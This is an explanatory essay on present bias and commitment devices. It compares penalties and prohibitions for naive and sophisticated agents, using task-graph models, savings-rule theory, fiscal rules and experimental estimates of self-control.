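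False hope can leave the agent better off. Kleinberg and Oren suggest the example of someone who takes up the violin believing that she will train for the concert stage, finds the training too demanding, and becomes a contented amateur. In invented numbers, the first lessons cost 2. After that, concert training costs 8, while the amateur route costs 3 and then 6. The reward is 12, and β is 0.5, so from a distance the reward feels like 6. At the start, the concert route feels like 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, which is just low enough for her to begin, while the amateur route feels like 2 + 0.5 × (3 + 6) = 6.5. After the lessons, concert training feels like 8 and the amateur route feels like 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, so she takes the amateur route and ends with 12 − 11 = 1. If a teacher had ruled out the concert route, she would never have started, because the amateur route alone felt like more than the reward.

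A designer can exploit the same error with rewards. In *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016), a family offers a daughter, also called Alice, 10 euros if she washes the car and then cleans her room. To her, the effort of washing the car is equivalent to losing 1 euro, and that of cleaning the room to losing 6. With β = 1/3, the whole plan feels like a gain of (10 − 6)/3 − 1 = 1/3, so she washes the car. When it is time to clean the room, the effort feels like 6 and the reward like only 3.33, so she stops, and the family gets a clean car without paying her. Albers and Kraft call such arrangements exploitative. Kleinberg and Oren had already raised the problem and proposed allowing rewards only at points that the agent will actually reach.

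A comparable rule for penalties would prevent the designer from relying on any plan that the agent won't carry out, but it would remove their advantage over prohibition. An agent whose plans always matched its behaviour would count the true costs of the route it takes, so the designer could get it to follow that route for the same reward by deleting all the others.

### Penalties that nobody pays

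The sign-up fee is one case of a more general method. If the designer knows a route that the agent would follow to the goal under some set of penalties, Albers and Kraft's algorithm PathAndFence moves the penalties to the actions that leave that route. It starts at the last state before the goal and works backwards. At each state, it compares the perceived cost of staying on the route with that of each action that leaves it. Wherever leaving would look at least as good as staying, the algorithm adds a fee that makes leaving look slightly worse.

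The algorithm works backwards because the agent only looks ahead. A fee at an early state doesn't affect decisions at later ones, so the algorithm never has to revise the fees it has already set. The agent stays on the route and incurs no fees. The reward needs to be only slightly larger than under the original penalties.

On the 1,600-exercise course, PathAndFence would set fees of no more than about 0.01, and none for roughly the last 400 sign-ups. A reward of about 2.02 would then be enough. This saves the designer more money and leaves Alice with a loss of almost 6. An inspector who looked only at the fees collected would find none and might conclude the scheme was harmless.

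Ma, Meir and colleagues (2020) note in *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* that these models leave out uncertainty about values and costs. The guarantee that nobody pays therefore also depends on the designer knowing β and every cost in advance.

PathAndFence doesn't find the route, and finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists do not expect any fast method to solve every case exactly. They therefore look for fast methods guaranteed to come within some factor of the best answer. For penalties, Albers and Kraft have a method whose reward is never more than twice the smallest possible. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee a factor of 1.08192 or less unless P equals NP, which is widely believed to be false.

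The factor of 2 comes from a bound on the reward. The algorithm first works out each task's perceived cost to the agent without any fees, then finds the route whose highest perceived cost is lowest. If that cost is ρ, no set of fees can work for a reward below ρ/β, because the agent has to take some route and fees never lower a task's perceived cost. The algorithm then sets fees that at most double the lowest remaining cost from any state, so a reward of 2ρ/β is sufficient. Some of these fees are high enough to act as bans, but others are on detours that the agent may take, so it may actually pay a fee, unlike with PathAndFence.

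Prohibitions are much harder to optimise. In a project with n states, no fast method can guarantee a reward within a factor smaller than √n/3 of what the best prohibition achieves. The 2017 paper gives this figure, and an early version of the 2016 paper proves the slightly weaker √n/4. For 900 states, √n/3 is 10, while the method in the 2016 paper guarantees a factor of 1 + √n, or 31.

This argument for penalties applies only when present bias is very strong. Keeping the cheapest route and deleting everything else never takes more than 1/β times the reward that the best prohibition needs. A barrier of 10 can therefore arise only when β is below 0.1, and the early proof obtains it with β = 1/33. The first half of the theorem implies that the same simple ban also comes within a factor of 1/β of the best penalties, so the ban matches the penalty algorithm's guarantee for any agent with β of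 0.5 or more. The designer can find the cheapest route easily, and an agent that finishes it never ends below 0.

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies how to steer an agent through particular tasks. A designer can delete tasks or add new ones, but cannot charge fees, and the aim is to make as few changes as possible. In the paper's example, an engineer called Bob is building a document-analysis system, and his team lead wants him to do a full evaluation. Bob has β = 0.5, so his reward of 36 feels like 18. He plans to take a shortcut that skips the evaluation. If the team lead blocks the shortcut, he switches to another route that also skips it. If she blocks that route too, every remaining route feels like 20, more than the reward does, and he gives up.

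The solution is to block the shortcut and add an easy connection from the second route to the evaluation. Bob sets out on the second route expecting to finish it. Partway along, the connection looks better to him than continuing (11 against 12), so he takes it and does the evaluation.

Here the designer adds an option to exploit the agent's wrong forecast. Bob's total effort is 31, although he refused a direct route through the evaluation that would have taken 30. His long-run welfare is 5, compared with 14 if his team lead had left the project alone. She may have good reasons for wanting the evaluation, but the number of changes doesn't measure how much worse off they leave Bob.

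Finding the fewest changes is NP-hard even on networks that are nearly trees, with few alternative connections between branches. Belova and colleagues find an efficient method for such networks when the possible routes also have few distinct total costs.

### Agents that see through the false hope

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies sophisticated agents on the same task graphs. Because these agents forecast their own choices correctly, they never start a project that they will abandon. On the 1,600-exercise course with a reward of 2.2, a sophisticated Alice would foresee that, after signing up to present, she would refuse to do it. She would therefore rule out the presentation, find the exercises too much work for the reward, and decline to start.

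Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a designer deletes tasks to motivate a sophisticated agent, the best result is always a single route, and that a fast algorithm can find it. They don't analyse penalties, but their reasoning also applies there. If a sophisticated agent reaches the goal under some set of penalties, it forecast its route correctly, so the reward covered the route's perceived cost at every step. Deleting all the other routes and removing the penalties can't raise that cost. The same reward therefore works under prohibition, so penalties lose their advantage when the agent is sophisticated.

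Sophisticated agents can still benefit from either a prohibition or a penalty. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, an agent with β = 0.5 does a first task that costs 3 and can then finish at once for another 3, or delay and finish for 5. With a reward of 9, the agent knows it would give up if it delayed, so it finishes at once. With a reward of 10, it foresees that it would delay and then finish. At the start, the perceived cost of doing so is 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 and the perceived reward is only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent refuses to begin, even though the reward is larger. Forbidding the delay, or charging a fee of just over 0.5 for it, leads the agent to complete the project and gain 10 − 6 = 4 instead of 0.

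Foresight can also lead an agent to take a reward too early. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 can take a single reward now or wait, and the reward grows over four waits from 1 to 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and 13.03. At the second-to-last chance, the agent prefers 6.86 now to 13.03 later, which it values at only 6.52. A sophisticated agent foresees this and works backwards. At each earlier chance, it expects to take the reward at the next one if it waits, so it prefers to take it immediately and ends up with 1. A naive agent waits until the second-to-last chance and gets 6.86. If a designer removes the second-to-last chance, the sophisticated agent waits for 13.03. A fee of 0.35 for taking the reward at that point has the same effect.

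When a task requires effort, a sophisticated agent's total effort is at most 1/β times the minimum. This bound no longer holds if the agent underestimates its bias even slightly. For example, an agent with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.51 will keep putting off a task whose required effort grows by a factor of 1.99 with each delay, like Asheim's procrastinator. After ten delays, the task takes about 974 times the original effort. An agent that overestimates its bias is much safer, because its effort is at most 1/β̂ times the minimum.

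On the exercise course, however, partial foresight makes Alice harder to mislead. She keeps working only while she believes she would go through with the presentation, so the reward multiplied by β̂ has to be at least 2. A naive Alice therefore needs a reward of 2, and an Alice with β̂ = 0.8 needs 2.5. If the sign-up fee is 0.02, a reward of 2.5 is enough, and Alice still spends 8 on exercises to collect that reward. A sophisticated Alice needs a reward of 4, the same as under the best prohibition.

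## Which is better when giving in is sometimes the right choice?

In the running example so far, indulging has always been a mistake. Suppose instead that one day in ten brings an emergency, when the tempting action is worth 20 now rather than 6. The later harm is still 10, so on those days the planner wants the agent to indulge, for a net gain of 10. For example, dipping into savings is usually a lapse, but sometimes it is the only way to pay for an urgent repair.

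Without a device, an agent with β = 0.5 indulges every day, and its expected long-run welfare is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 10 = −2.6. A ban raises this to 0 but also blocks the action in emergencies, when indulging is the right choice. A penalty of 1 does better because it stops the agent only on ordinary days. In an emergency, the later self values the action at 20 − 5 = 15, so it indulges despite the penalty. Welfare on those days is 10 − 1 = 9, so expected welfare is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

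| Device | Ordinary day | Emergency | Expected long-run welfare | What an agent with β̂ = 0.55 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | indulges, −4 | acts, +10 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | indulges, −4.5 | acts, +9.5 | −3.1 | 0.95 |
| Penalty of 1 | resists, 0 | acts, +9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Penalty of 6 | resists, 0 | acts, +4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ban | resists, 0 | cannot act, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with β̂ = 0.55 again expects a penalty of 0.5 to be enough on ordinary days. It chooses this penalty because it forecasts that it will do better with it than with any other device in the table, but it actually does worse.

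An outsider who sets the penalty can avoid this error without knowing β. The immediate pleasure on an ordinary day is 6, so a penalty of 6 deters even an agent with β = 0, which ignores the future. The agent still acts in an emergency, and expected welfare is 0.4. A penalty between 10 and 15 is too high, because the later self still acts in an emergency but the penalty exceeds the planner's gain of 10, so the agent would be better off with a ban.

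The ranking also depends on how common emergencies are. Once they make up more than about 29 per cent of days, a ban is worse than no device. A penalty of 1 remains better than no device until emergencies reach 80 per cent of days.

If someone else could recognise an emergency, a ban with an exception would give the agent the full gain of 1. But only the agent knows how urgent its need is, and on an ordinary day its later self has a reason to claim an emergency.

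### Needs that vary by degree

A small penalty works well here because the pleasure of giving in differs greatly between ordinary urges and emergencies. Suppose instead that the pleasure is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20, with the harm still at 10. The planner wants the agent to act when the pleasure exceeds 10, but the later self acts whenever it exceeds 5. Without a device, expected welfare is about 1.9. A penalty of 1 raises the later self's threshold to 6, which prevents a few bad choices, but the agent still acts 70 per cent of the time and incurs the penalty each time. Expected welfare falls to 1.4.

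If the pleasure ranges only from 4 to 12, few needs justify acting. Expected welfare is then −1.3 without a device, −1.5 with a penalty of 1 and 0 with a ban. No penalty beats both freedom and a ban in either case. When needs are evenly spread, a penalty stops too few bad choices to make up for the welfare the agent loses when it acts anyway and is penalised.

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied this problem for a person who decides how much to spend now and how much to save. The person has total resources y, spends c now and keeps k for later. Only the person observes θ, a number that measures how urgent the present need is. The later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where U and W give the well-being from spending now and later. The planner wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k).

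Before the need arises, the planner chooses a menu of allowed combinations of c and k. The planner can restrict the agent by taking combinations off the menu, and can penalise high spending by allowing it only in combinations where c + k is less than y, so that some of the money disappears. Economists call this kind of penalty "money burning" because nobody receives what the agent loses.

The simplest restriction is a minimum-savings rule, which caps present spending and leaves the person free to spend any amount up to the cap. In an invented example, a person has 90 to divide across periods, and their well-being in each period is the logarithm of what they spend. β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. The best rule here caps present spending at 50.

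| Need (θ) | Spending the planner wants | Spending without a rule | Spending under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.25 | 50 | 54.9 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 54 | 58.7 | 50 |

The cap binds when the need is above 1. The average need in that range is 1.25, for which the planner would choose 50. People with the most urgent needs therefore get too little, but letting them spend more would also let others do so without good reason. At β = 0.5, the best cap falls to 45. Even the person with the least need would want to spend that much, so everyone spends 45 regardless of need.

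Amador and colleagues explain why the later self should have no flexibility at the highest levels of need. A later self with need θ spends what the planner would choose for a need of θ/β. If β = 0.8, a later self with a need of 1.2 spends what the planner would choose for a need of 1.5, the highest possible. Above 1.2, the later self wants to spend more than the planner would choose for any possible need, so the planner gains nothing by letting spending vary with need.

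### When a simple limit is enough

Whether a minimum-savings rule is the best possible menu depends on how likely different needs are. Let f(θ) be the density of needs and F(θ) the probability that the need is no greater than θ. Amador and colleagues prove that a minimum-savings rule alone is optimal if and only if

(1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

is increasing at every need below the point where the cap starts to bind. For a smooth density, this means that f must not fall too steeply as needs grow. At β = 0.5, a need that is 1 per cent greater must not be more than about 3 per cent less likely. At β = 0.8, the limit is about 6 per cent, so the condition is easier to meet when the bias is mild. Evenly spread needs always satisfy it, and so do several common bell-shaped or declining distributions for some values of their parameters.

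To see why the condition is needed, suppose the planner removes a middle range of spending levels from the menu. People who would have chosen a level in that range move to one end of it. Those who move down spend less, which helps, and those who move up spend more, which hurts. If the density falls steeply across the range, most people are near the lower end and move down, so removing the range works better than a simple cap. A failure of the condition is therefore not necessarily an argument for penalties, since a more complicated restriction may also beat a simple cap.

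The emergency example is far from satisfying the condition. Nearly all the probability is on the ordinary urge and none is between that and the emergency, so the density drops abruptly. This is why the example favours penalties more than one with gradually varying needs would.

The case for a limit is stronger if resisting temptation takes effort, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. Amador and colleagues find that a minimum-savings rule is then optimal under a wider range of conditions. They also apply their results to school-leaving ages and caps on government spending, where one party knows the circumstances but another disagrees with its priorities.

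### When penalties belong in the best rule

Amador and colleagues also claimed that money burning is never necessary when there are only two possible levels of need, and that the best menu never imposes it on the agent with the greatest need when need varies continuously. Ambrus and Egorov (2013) showed in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* that both claims are wrong.

The original argument for two needs starts with a menu whose emergency option burns some money. The planner could change that option so that the agent spends more now and keeps less for later, in proportions that make it no more tempting on an ordinary day, and could continue until the option wasted nothing. But the planner cannot make this change once the option leaves nothing for later. In an earlier version, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, Ambrus and Egorov (2012) traced the error to an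 implicit assumption that the agent always keeps something for each period.

A savings example shows what happens when that assumption fails. An agent has 10 in savings. Each unit it keeps is worth 1 later, and each unit it spends now is worth 0.8 on an ordinary day or 2 in an emergency, so the planner wants to spend only in emergencies. With β = 0.5, the later self values a saved unit at 0.5, so without a rule it spends everything even on an ordinary day.

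Suppose the planner lets the later self either leave all 10 in the account or close it and receive 6.25, with the other 3.75 destroyed. On an ordinary day, the later self values both choices at 5, so it sticks to the plan and leaves the money in the account. In an emergency, it closes the account, and the 6.25 it receives is worth 12.5. If emergencies have a probability of 0.1, the planner's expected welfare is 10.25, compared with 10 if the agent can never touch the account and 9.2 if it has free access.

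In this example, no other menu does better unless the probability of an emergency is above about 21 per cent, in which case free access is best. The emergency must also be serious enough to justify the waste. If spending were worth only 1.5 per unit in an emergency, the 6.25 would be worth about 9.4, and the agent would do better to leave the money where it was.

Ambrus and Egorov find a similar pattern in their general analysis of two needs. When no rule can achieve everything the planner wants, the best rule is more likely to include withdrawal penalties if the emergency is rare and severe. Strengthening the bias does not consistently make penalties more or less likely. In the savings example, an agent with β of 0.8 or more keeps its savings on ordinary days without a penalty. At β = 0.4, the planner would have to reduce the payout to 5, which is worth 10 in an emergency. Leaving the savings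 untouched is worth at least as much. A penalty therefore helps only when β is between 0.4 and 0.8.

### Where the penalty goes

In these comparisons, a penalty counts as a pure loss. That is reasonable for wasted time or a long journey to a casino, but someone else receives the money from a fine. If the recipient's gain counts as much as the agent's loss, the fine itself causes no overall loss, and only its effect on behaviour matters.

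This changes the result for the agent whose pleasure ranges evenly from 0 to 20. Suppose there are many such agents, and they share all the penalties equally.

| Device | Agent acts when pleasure exceeds | Average welfare if penalties are waste | Average welfare if agents share them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Penalty of 1 | 6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Penalty of 5 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ban | never | 0 | 0 |

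A penalty of 5 makes every agent act exactly when the planner would want it to, because it equals the part of the harm that the later self ignores, (1 − β) × 10. Half the agents act and pay 5, so each agent receives 2.5 back when the money is shared equally among all of them. If nobody received the money, the penalty would be no better than a ban.

*Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule for early withdrawals from retirement savings. If everyone has the same β and money in retirement is worth the same to everyone, the government can achieve the best possible outcome by charging a withdrawal penalty of 1 − β and redistributing the proceeds. With β = 0.6, a person who withdraws 100 would receive 60.

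When people value extra money less as they have more of it, the best penalty in the paper's simulations is slightly below 1 − β, because those who withdraw early tend to have the greatest needs. Choosing between a penalty and a locked account matters much less in these simulations than having one of them. At β = 0.6, an account with the best single penalty improves welfare by as much as a 2.79 per cent increase in everyone's wealth would. Combining a freely available account with one that stays locked until retirement achieves 2.54 per cent, and no system could achieve more than 2.88 per cent. At β = 0.4, the combination is slightly better than the penalty, at 9.67 per cent against 9.63.

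The households in this model are fully naive, but this doesn't weaken the penalty, because the government sets it. The model does rely on everyone having the same β. When β varies, no single penalty suits everyone, and Beshears and colleagues report that a locked account becomes an important part of a good system.

Amador and colleagues rule out payments between people with different needs, partly to separate commitment from insurance. Their theorem therefore supports limits over wasteful penalties, but not over fines that benefit someone else. Whose gain counts depends on the purpose of the device. An agent that promises to pay a charity if it fails may regard the payment as a loss, while an outsider concerned with everyone's welfare would count the charity's gain.

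Fines cannot always replace wasteful penalties. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* considers an employer who relies on a better-informed employee but wants to influence the employee's choices. If a minimum wage limits how much the employer can deduct from the employee's pay, the best contract may include a burdensome procedure for certain choices, even though the procedure benefits nobody.

### When nobody can enforce a ban

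So far, the agent has been unable to break a limit. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, consider a government that can always break its limits. It knows more than the public about the need for spending but gives too much weight to the present. The public can penalise borrowing but cannot rule out any level of it. The penalties hurt the public as well as the government and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. This matters in practice because 92 countries had fiscal rules in 2015 and, according to the International Monetary Fund, governments comply with their limits only about half the time.

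Halac and Yared find that the best rule in this setting imposes either no penalty or the largest one available. Under a condition on the distribution of needs, this rule is a deficit limit, with no penalty for governments that stay within it and the maximum penalty for those that exceed it.

If the maximum penalty is severe enough, even a government with the greatest need obeys, and the limit works like the enforceable cap in Amador and colleagues' model. If the maximum penalty is weaker, the public can either relax the limit until every government is willing to obey, which permits more overspending, or keep a tighter limit and accept that governments with the greatest needs will break it and trigger the penalty.

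The second option is better only if penalties are weak and very great needs are relatively unlikely. A well-designed rule may therefore involve violations in a severe crisis. If needs are evenly spread, the public should relax the limit instead. In the earlier example with 90 to divide, the limit would rise above 50. With no penalty, it would reach 58.7, the most that anyone wants to spend.

Stronger penalties allow a tighter limit. They also reduce violations, so the public suffers from the penalties less often. Halac and Yared conclude that a country should tighten its limit when it improves its enforcement.

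Halac and Yared's finding about intermediate penalties applies when the government can adjust its borrowing by small amounts. The agent in the emergency example must either indulge fully or abstain, so the small penalty there does not contradict their finding. They acknowledge that intermediate penalties can be best at such extremes, and cite Ambrus and Egorov for examples. They also note that if penalties hurt only the government and could vary widely enough, intermediate penalties would achieve exactly what the public wants. Here too, the case for a finely adjusted penalty depends on whether it destroys anything the rule-maker values.

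### What misjudgement changes

With or without emergencies, a mistaken forecast distorts the rule an agent chooses for itself but not the response of the last self, which has no later self to predict. In the emergency example, a fully naive agent would decline the penalty of 1 if it could, because it expects to resist on ordinary days without help and to gain an average of 1 from emergencies. With the penalty, it would expect to gain 0.9.

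A limit on an amount is less sensitive to this mistake than a penalty on a single act. Suppose the person with 90 to divide has a true β of 0.8 but a β̂ of 0.9. This person underestimates the bias and would set the cap at about 51.9 instead of 50. That is too loose, but it still prevents the worst overspending. In this example, any cap from 50 up to 58.7 is better than none, and tighter caps within that range help more, so better self-knowledge always improves the result.

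Even a fully naive person might accept some limit. Someone with β̂ = 1 expects to spend at most 54, so a free cap at 54 would seem pointless but harmless to them. Yet it would restrict their spending whenever the need was above 1.2. These advantages depend on the person being unable to evade the cap, which would otherwise act as a penalty.

Misjudgement matters more when a rule relies on what will happen after the current decision. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) studies a government that makes repeated spending decisions and whose needs tend to persist from one period to the next. The best long-term rule discourages overspending today by threatening to make tomorrow's limits too lax. This threat is greater for a government with low needs, because its needs will probably still be low tomorrow and lax limits would let it overspend again. A naive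 government would expect to spend wisely tomorrow under any limits, so the threat would not restrain it.

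## Do people know themselves well enough to pick the right device?

The models so far assume a value for β̂, but whether real people buy a commitment device, and whether it works, depends on the value they actually have. In the running example, an agent with a true β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.55 buys a penalty that fails, while one with a β̂ of 0.8 buys nothing. Economists estimate β̂ by asking people what they will do and then recording what they do.

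### Comparing forecasts with behaviour

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 people choose, over seven weeks, how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or at a later date. People chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives an estimated β of 0.83. They also predicted how much immediate work they would choose, and these predictions showed little awareness of the bias. According to another version of the paper's abstract, participants understood 9 to 18 per cent of the bias, which implies a β̂ of about 0.97 or 0.98.

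Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, ran a larger experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. On average, members forecast 11.5 visits in the next four weeks, but those who received no reward for going went 7.2 times. With a reward of $7 per visit, the average forecast was 17.7 visits and average attendance was 13.3.

The gap between forecast and behaviour shows how far β̂ is above β, but not the value of either. To estimate those values, Carrera and colleagues also needed to know how much members wanted to change their own behaviour. Suppose a member expects to go eight times. If she cares only about the money, raising her reward by 10 cents per visit is worth about 80 cents to her. If she would pay more than that, she must also value the extra incentive the reward gives her later self. A naive member wouldn't pay more, because she expects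 to go as often as she should anyway.

Members did pay more, valuing an extra visit by their future selves at $1.78 on average. This figure excludes the first dollar of reward, where the effect was suspiciously large. So they knew they had a problem, but their forecasts were still far too high. Carrera and colleagues fitted the β model to these data and estimated a β of 0.55 and a β̂ of 0.84.

They also list estimates from five other studies that measured both parameters. The last column of the table shows 1 − β̂ divided by 1 − β, the share of the bias that people foresee.

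| Behaviour | β | β̂ | Share of the bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription tasks | 0.85 | 1 | 0% |
| Payday loans | 0.74 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Giving up smoking | 0.67 | 0.85 | 45% |
| Going to the gym | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Treating high blood pressure in India | 0.37 | 0.80 | 32% |
| Using insecticide-treated bed nets | 0.31 | 0.73 | 39% |

In most of these studies, people foresee between a third and a half of their bias. The borrowers in Hunt Allcott and colleagues' study predict their bias much more accurately. The transcription estimates are Augenblick and Rabin's, although their published β is 0.83.

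Choosing a penalty closer to the one needed doesn't make the agent any safer. Suppose the pleasure in the running example is 9 rather than 6, so that giving in costs the agent 1 in long-run welfare. An agent with the gym members' parameters needs a penalty of 3.5 but chooses 0.6, gives in, and ends at −1.6. An agent with the borrowers' parameters needs 1.6 but chooses 1.3, also gives in, and ends at −2.3. A ban would leave both at 0. Heidhues and Kőszegi predicted this pattern. The calculation here uses estimated parameters instead of invented ones, but it keeps their assumption that each agent is certain of its forecast.

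The estimates have weaknesses. Carrera and colleagues did not pay members for accurate forecasts, because a member who knows her weakness might then forecast too high to give herself a reason to go. Some members may also have reported hopes rather than expectations, or underestimated how busy they would be. To address this, Carrera and colleagues compared members who had received information about overoptimism with members who had not. The information lowered β̂, but the estimate of β was 0.54 in both groups, and the estimated benefit of a visit hardly differed. If the apparent naivety were really unexpected busyness, these other estimates would probably have changed too. This is a good check, but it comes from one gym whose members volunteered for the study.

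### Why dates alone are not enough

It would be much cheaper to infer the bias from records of when people act, such as the dates they file their taxes or join a pension plan. Laibson's model shows why this is hard. In it, the cost of doing the chore on any given day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and each day of delay costs $5.

A sophisticated person with β = 0.7 does the chore on the first day it costs less than $14.68, and so has a 37 per cent chance of doing it on any given day. A fully naive person with the same β waits for a cost below $14, and so has a 35 per cent chance. Someone with no bias, for whom a day's delay costs $2.69 instead of $5, has the same cut-off as the sophisticated person, so they finish on the same dates.

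An observer who knows only the dates, and not how much delay harms each person, could not tell the unbiased person from the sophisticated one. Even an observer who knew everything else would need a great many observations to tell the sophisticated person from the naive one. Yet the three would respond very differently to the offer of a device. This is why the experimenters ask people for forecasts, or compare choices made in advance with choices made on the day.

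### Why experience may not correct the error

People remain so optimistic about their self-control despite plenty of evidence, partly because a lapse has more than one explanation. In the running example, an agent with β̂ = 0.8 expects to resist but gives in. It thinks that its later self gives in only when the pleasure exceeds 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it is sure of its β̂, it will conclude that the pleasure was above 8, when it was really 6.

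This conclusion makes the net loss from giving in seem to be less than 2 instead of 4, because the agent now sets a pleasure of more than 8 against a harm of 10. Although it has learned that it gives in, it would still pay less than 2 for a ban that is worth 4 to it. It could find a large enough penalty by raising the penalty after every failure, since a penalty of 1 works whatever the agent believes about why it gives in. That method becomes unreliable if the temptation varies from day to day, because the agent can blame each failure on an unusually bad day.

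Commitment devices can also get in the way of learning. Someone who keeps no alcohol in the house never finds out what she would do if there were some. A restriction that holds protects an agent that misjudges its future choices, but doesn't correct the misjudgement. If a penalty fails to deter the agent, the agent incurs the penalty but at least gets some evidence about how it behaves.

The gym is a good place to learn about one's own behaviour, since members' attendance was fairly stable and their past visits predicted their future ones well. Carrera and colleagues first showed members a graph of their own visits over the previous twenty weeks, which had no effect on their forecasts. In later rounds they also asked members to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This worked better,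 but members still failed to foresee about half of their bias minutes after looking at their record. β̂ was 0.78 among members who received this treatment, compared with 0.86 among those who received no information, and they foresaw 49 per cent of their bias rather than 30 per cent.

Learning is not hopeless. Carrera and colleagues cite the work on payday loans as evidence that people sometimes learn from their own past behaviour.

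### When a device looks worth having

People who know their own bias will want a commitment device only if it seems worth its cost. Laibson showed that even a sophisticated person can refuse a free binding deadline for the chore. Committing to do it on the first day costs her $20 on average. If she leaves the date open, she waits for a cheap day, and the chore and the delays together cost $15.97. The best possible rule, acting whenever the cost is below $20, would cost $15. Her bias therefore costs her less than a dollar, while the deadline would cost her about four dollars more than leaving the date open.

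In this example, a sophisticated person accepts the deadline if a day's delay costs between about $10.80 and $37. Above that range she doesn't need it, because she would act at once anyway. A partially naive person with the same β of 0.7 but a β̂ of 0.85 accepts it only between about $14.80 and $27. The range is narrower at both ends because this person underrates the harm of leaving the date open and expects to act promptly without a deadline in more cases.

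Some people who turn a device down need it. Suppose the chore always costs between $18 and $22, so there is little to gain from waiting, and delay again costs $5 a day. Without a deadline, a sophisticated person expects to lose $23.68, so a deadline is worth $3.68 to her. The person with a β̂ of 0.85 expects to lose only $20.38, so she would pay no more than 38 cents for one. In fact she will never do the chore and will lose $5 a day indefinitely, because each day putting it off feels like a cost of 0.7 × (20.38 + 5) = $17.77, which is less than the $18 minimum cost of doing it today.

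Setting up a device usually takes some money, or at least time. Laibson finds that a price of $5 removes most of the cases in which a sophisticated person would commit to a $20 chore. The remaining cases are chores with a very predictable cost and little loss from delay, and chores where both the uncertainty and the loss are enormous. With a β̂ of 0.85, a price of $3.53 eliminates the predictable chores as well. He concludes that a demand for commitment is "a special case rather than the general case", and notes that very few commitment products have appeared on the market without behavioural economists or their students behind them.

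Laibson's deadline is a crude restriction because it forces the person to act on a fixed day, however inconvenient that is. Spending limits allow more flexibility, and demand for them is stronger.

### Penalties and bans side by side

In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015) let people choose how strictly to bind themselves. Their 1,045 participants came from a panel chosen to resemble the US adult population. Each divided $50, $100 or $500 between a "Freedom Account", which allowed withdrawals after the first week, and one or more "Goal Accounts", which either penalised or prohibited withdrawals before a date the participant chose.

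In the first experiment, each of 495 participants saw only one kind of Goal Account. When both accounts paid 22 per cent interest, the Goal Account attracted 39 per cent of the money if the penalty was 10 per cent of the withdrawal, 45 per cent if the penalty was 20 per cent, and 56 per cent if early withdrawal was banned. The difference between the two penalties could be due to chance, but the ban's lead over each was larger than chance would explain. Replacing the 10 per cent penalty with a ban attracted about as much extra money as raising the account's interest rate by a percentage point.

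The second experiment offered 150 participants both the account with the 10 per cent penalty and the one with the ban. They put 34 per cent of their money in the ban account and 16 per cent in the penalty account. Of these participants, 37 used only the ban account, 8 used only the penalty account, and about half used both. Those who used both tended to set earlier dates for the penalty account, so some may have wanted a mild restraint for the near future and a firm one for later.

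An agent that knows its bias would prefer the ban because it can safely lock away more. Suppose a saver with β = 0.7 wants to spread 100 evenly over two periods, and her well-being in each period is the logarithm of what she spends. Under a ban she locks away 50. With a 10 per cent penalty she can safely lock away only 43.5, because if she deposited more, her later self would pay the penalty to withdraw some of it. With a 20 per cent penalty the safe amount is 45.7. A sophisticated saver therefore deposits more as the account becomes stricter, as the participants did on average.

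The savers need not have been fully sophisticated. A saver with the same β but a β̂ of 0.85 would also deposit more in the stricter accounts, locking away 48.3 with the 10 per cent penalty and 50 with the 20 per cent penalty or the ban. In the 10 per cent account, however, she later withdraws about 4.6 and pays nearly 0.5 in penalties, whereas under the ban her mistake costs her nothing. In a later version of the study, *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (2019), Beshears and colleagues accordingly take the pattern as a sign of full or partial sophistication and leave the effect on welfare open.

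The researchers trust the rise in deposits more than the level of deposits. People might put some money in something called a Goal Account just to please the researchers, but participants in the first experiment didn't know that others had stricter or looser accounts, so a wish to please would not explain why the strictest account did best.

Naive participants do show up in another part of the results. When the Goal Account paid 23 per cent interest against 22 per cent for the Freedom Account, it attracted about 60 per cent of the money however strict it was. The extra interest draws in people who see no need for commitment and for whom strictness is only a drawback. As the account gets stricter, they deposit less and people who want to be bound deposit more, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out. American retirement accounts also pay a premium, through tax relief, so raising their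 withdrawal penalties might not attract more savings.

Beshears and colleagues tested an account that prohibited early withdrawals unless the participant declared a financial emergency, which nobody would check. Participants put 45 per cent of the money in this account, compared with 54 per cent for a full ban in the same experiment. This result fits poorly with the view that people want to be bound but also want a way out in emergencies. Participants may have seen that the declaration would be too easy to make.

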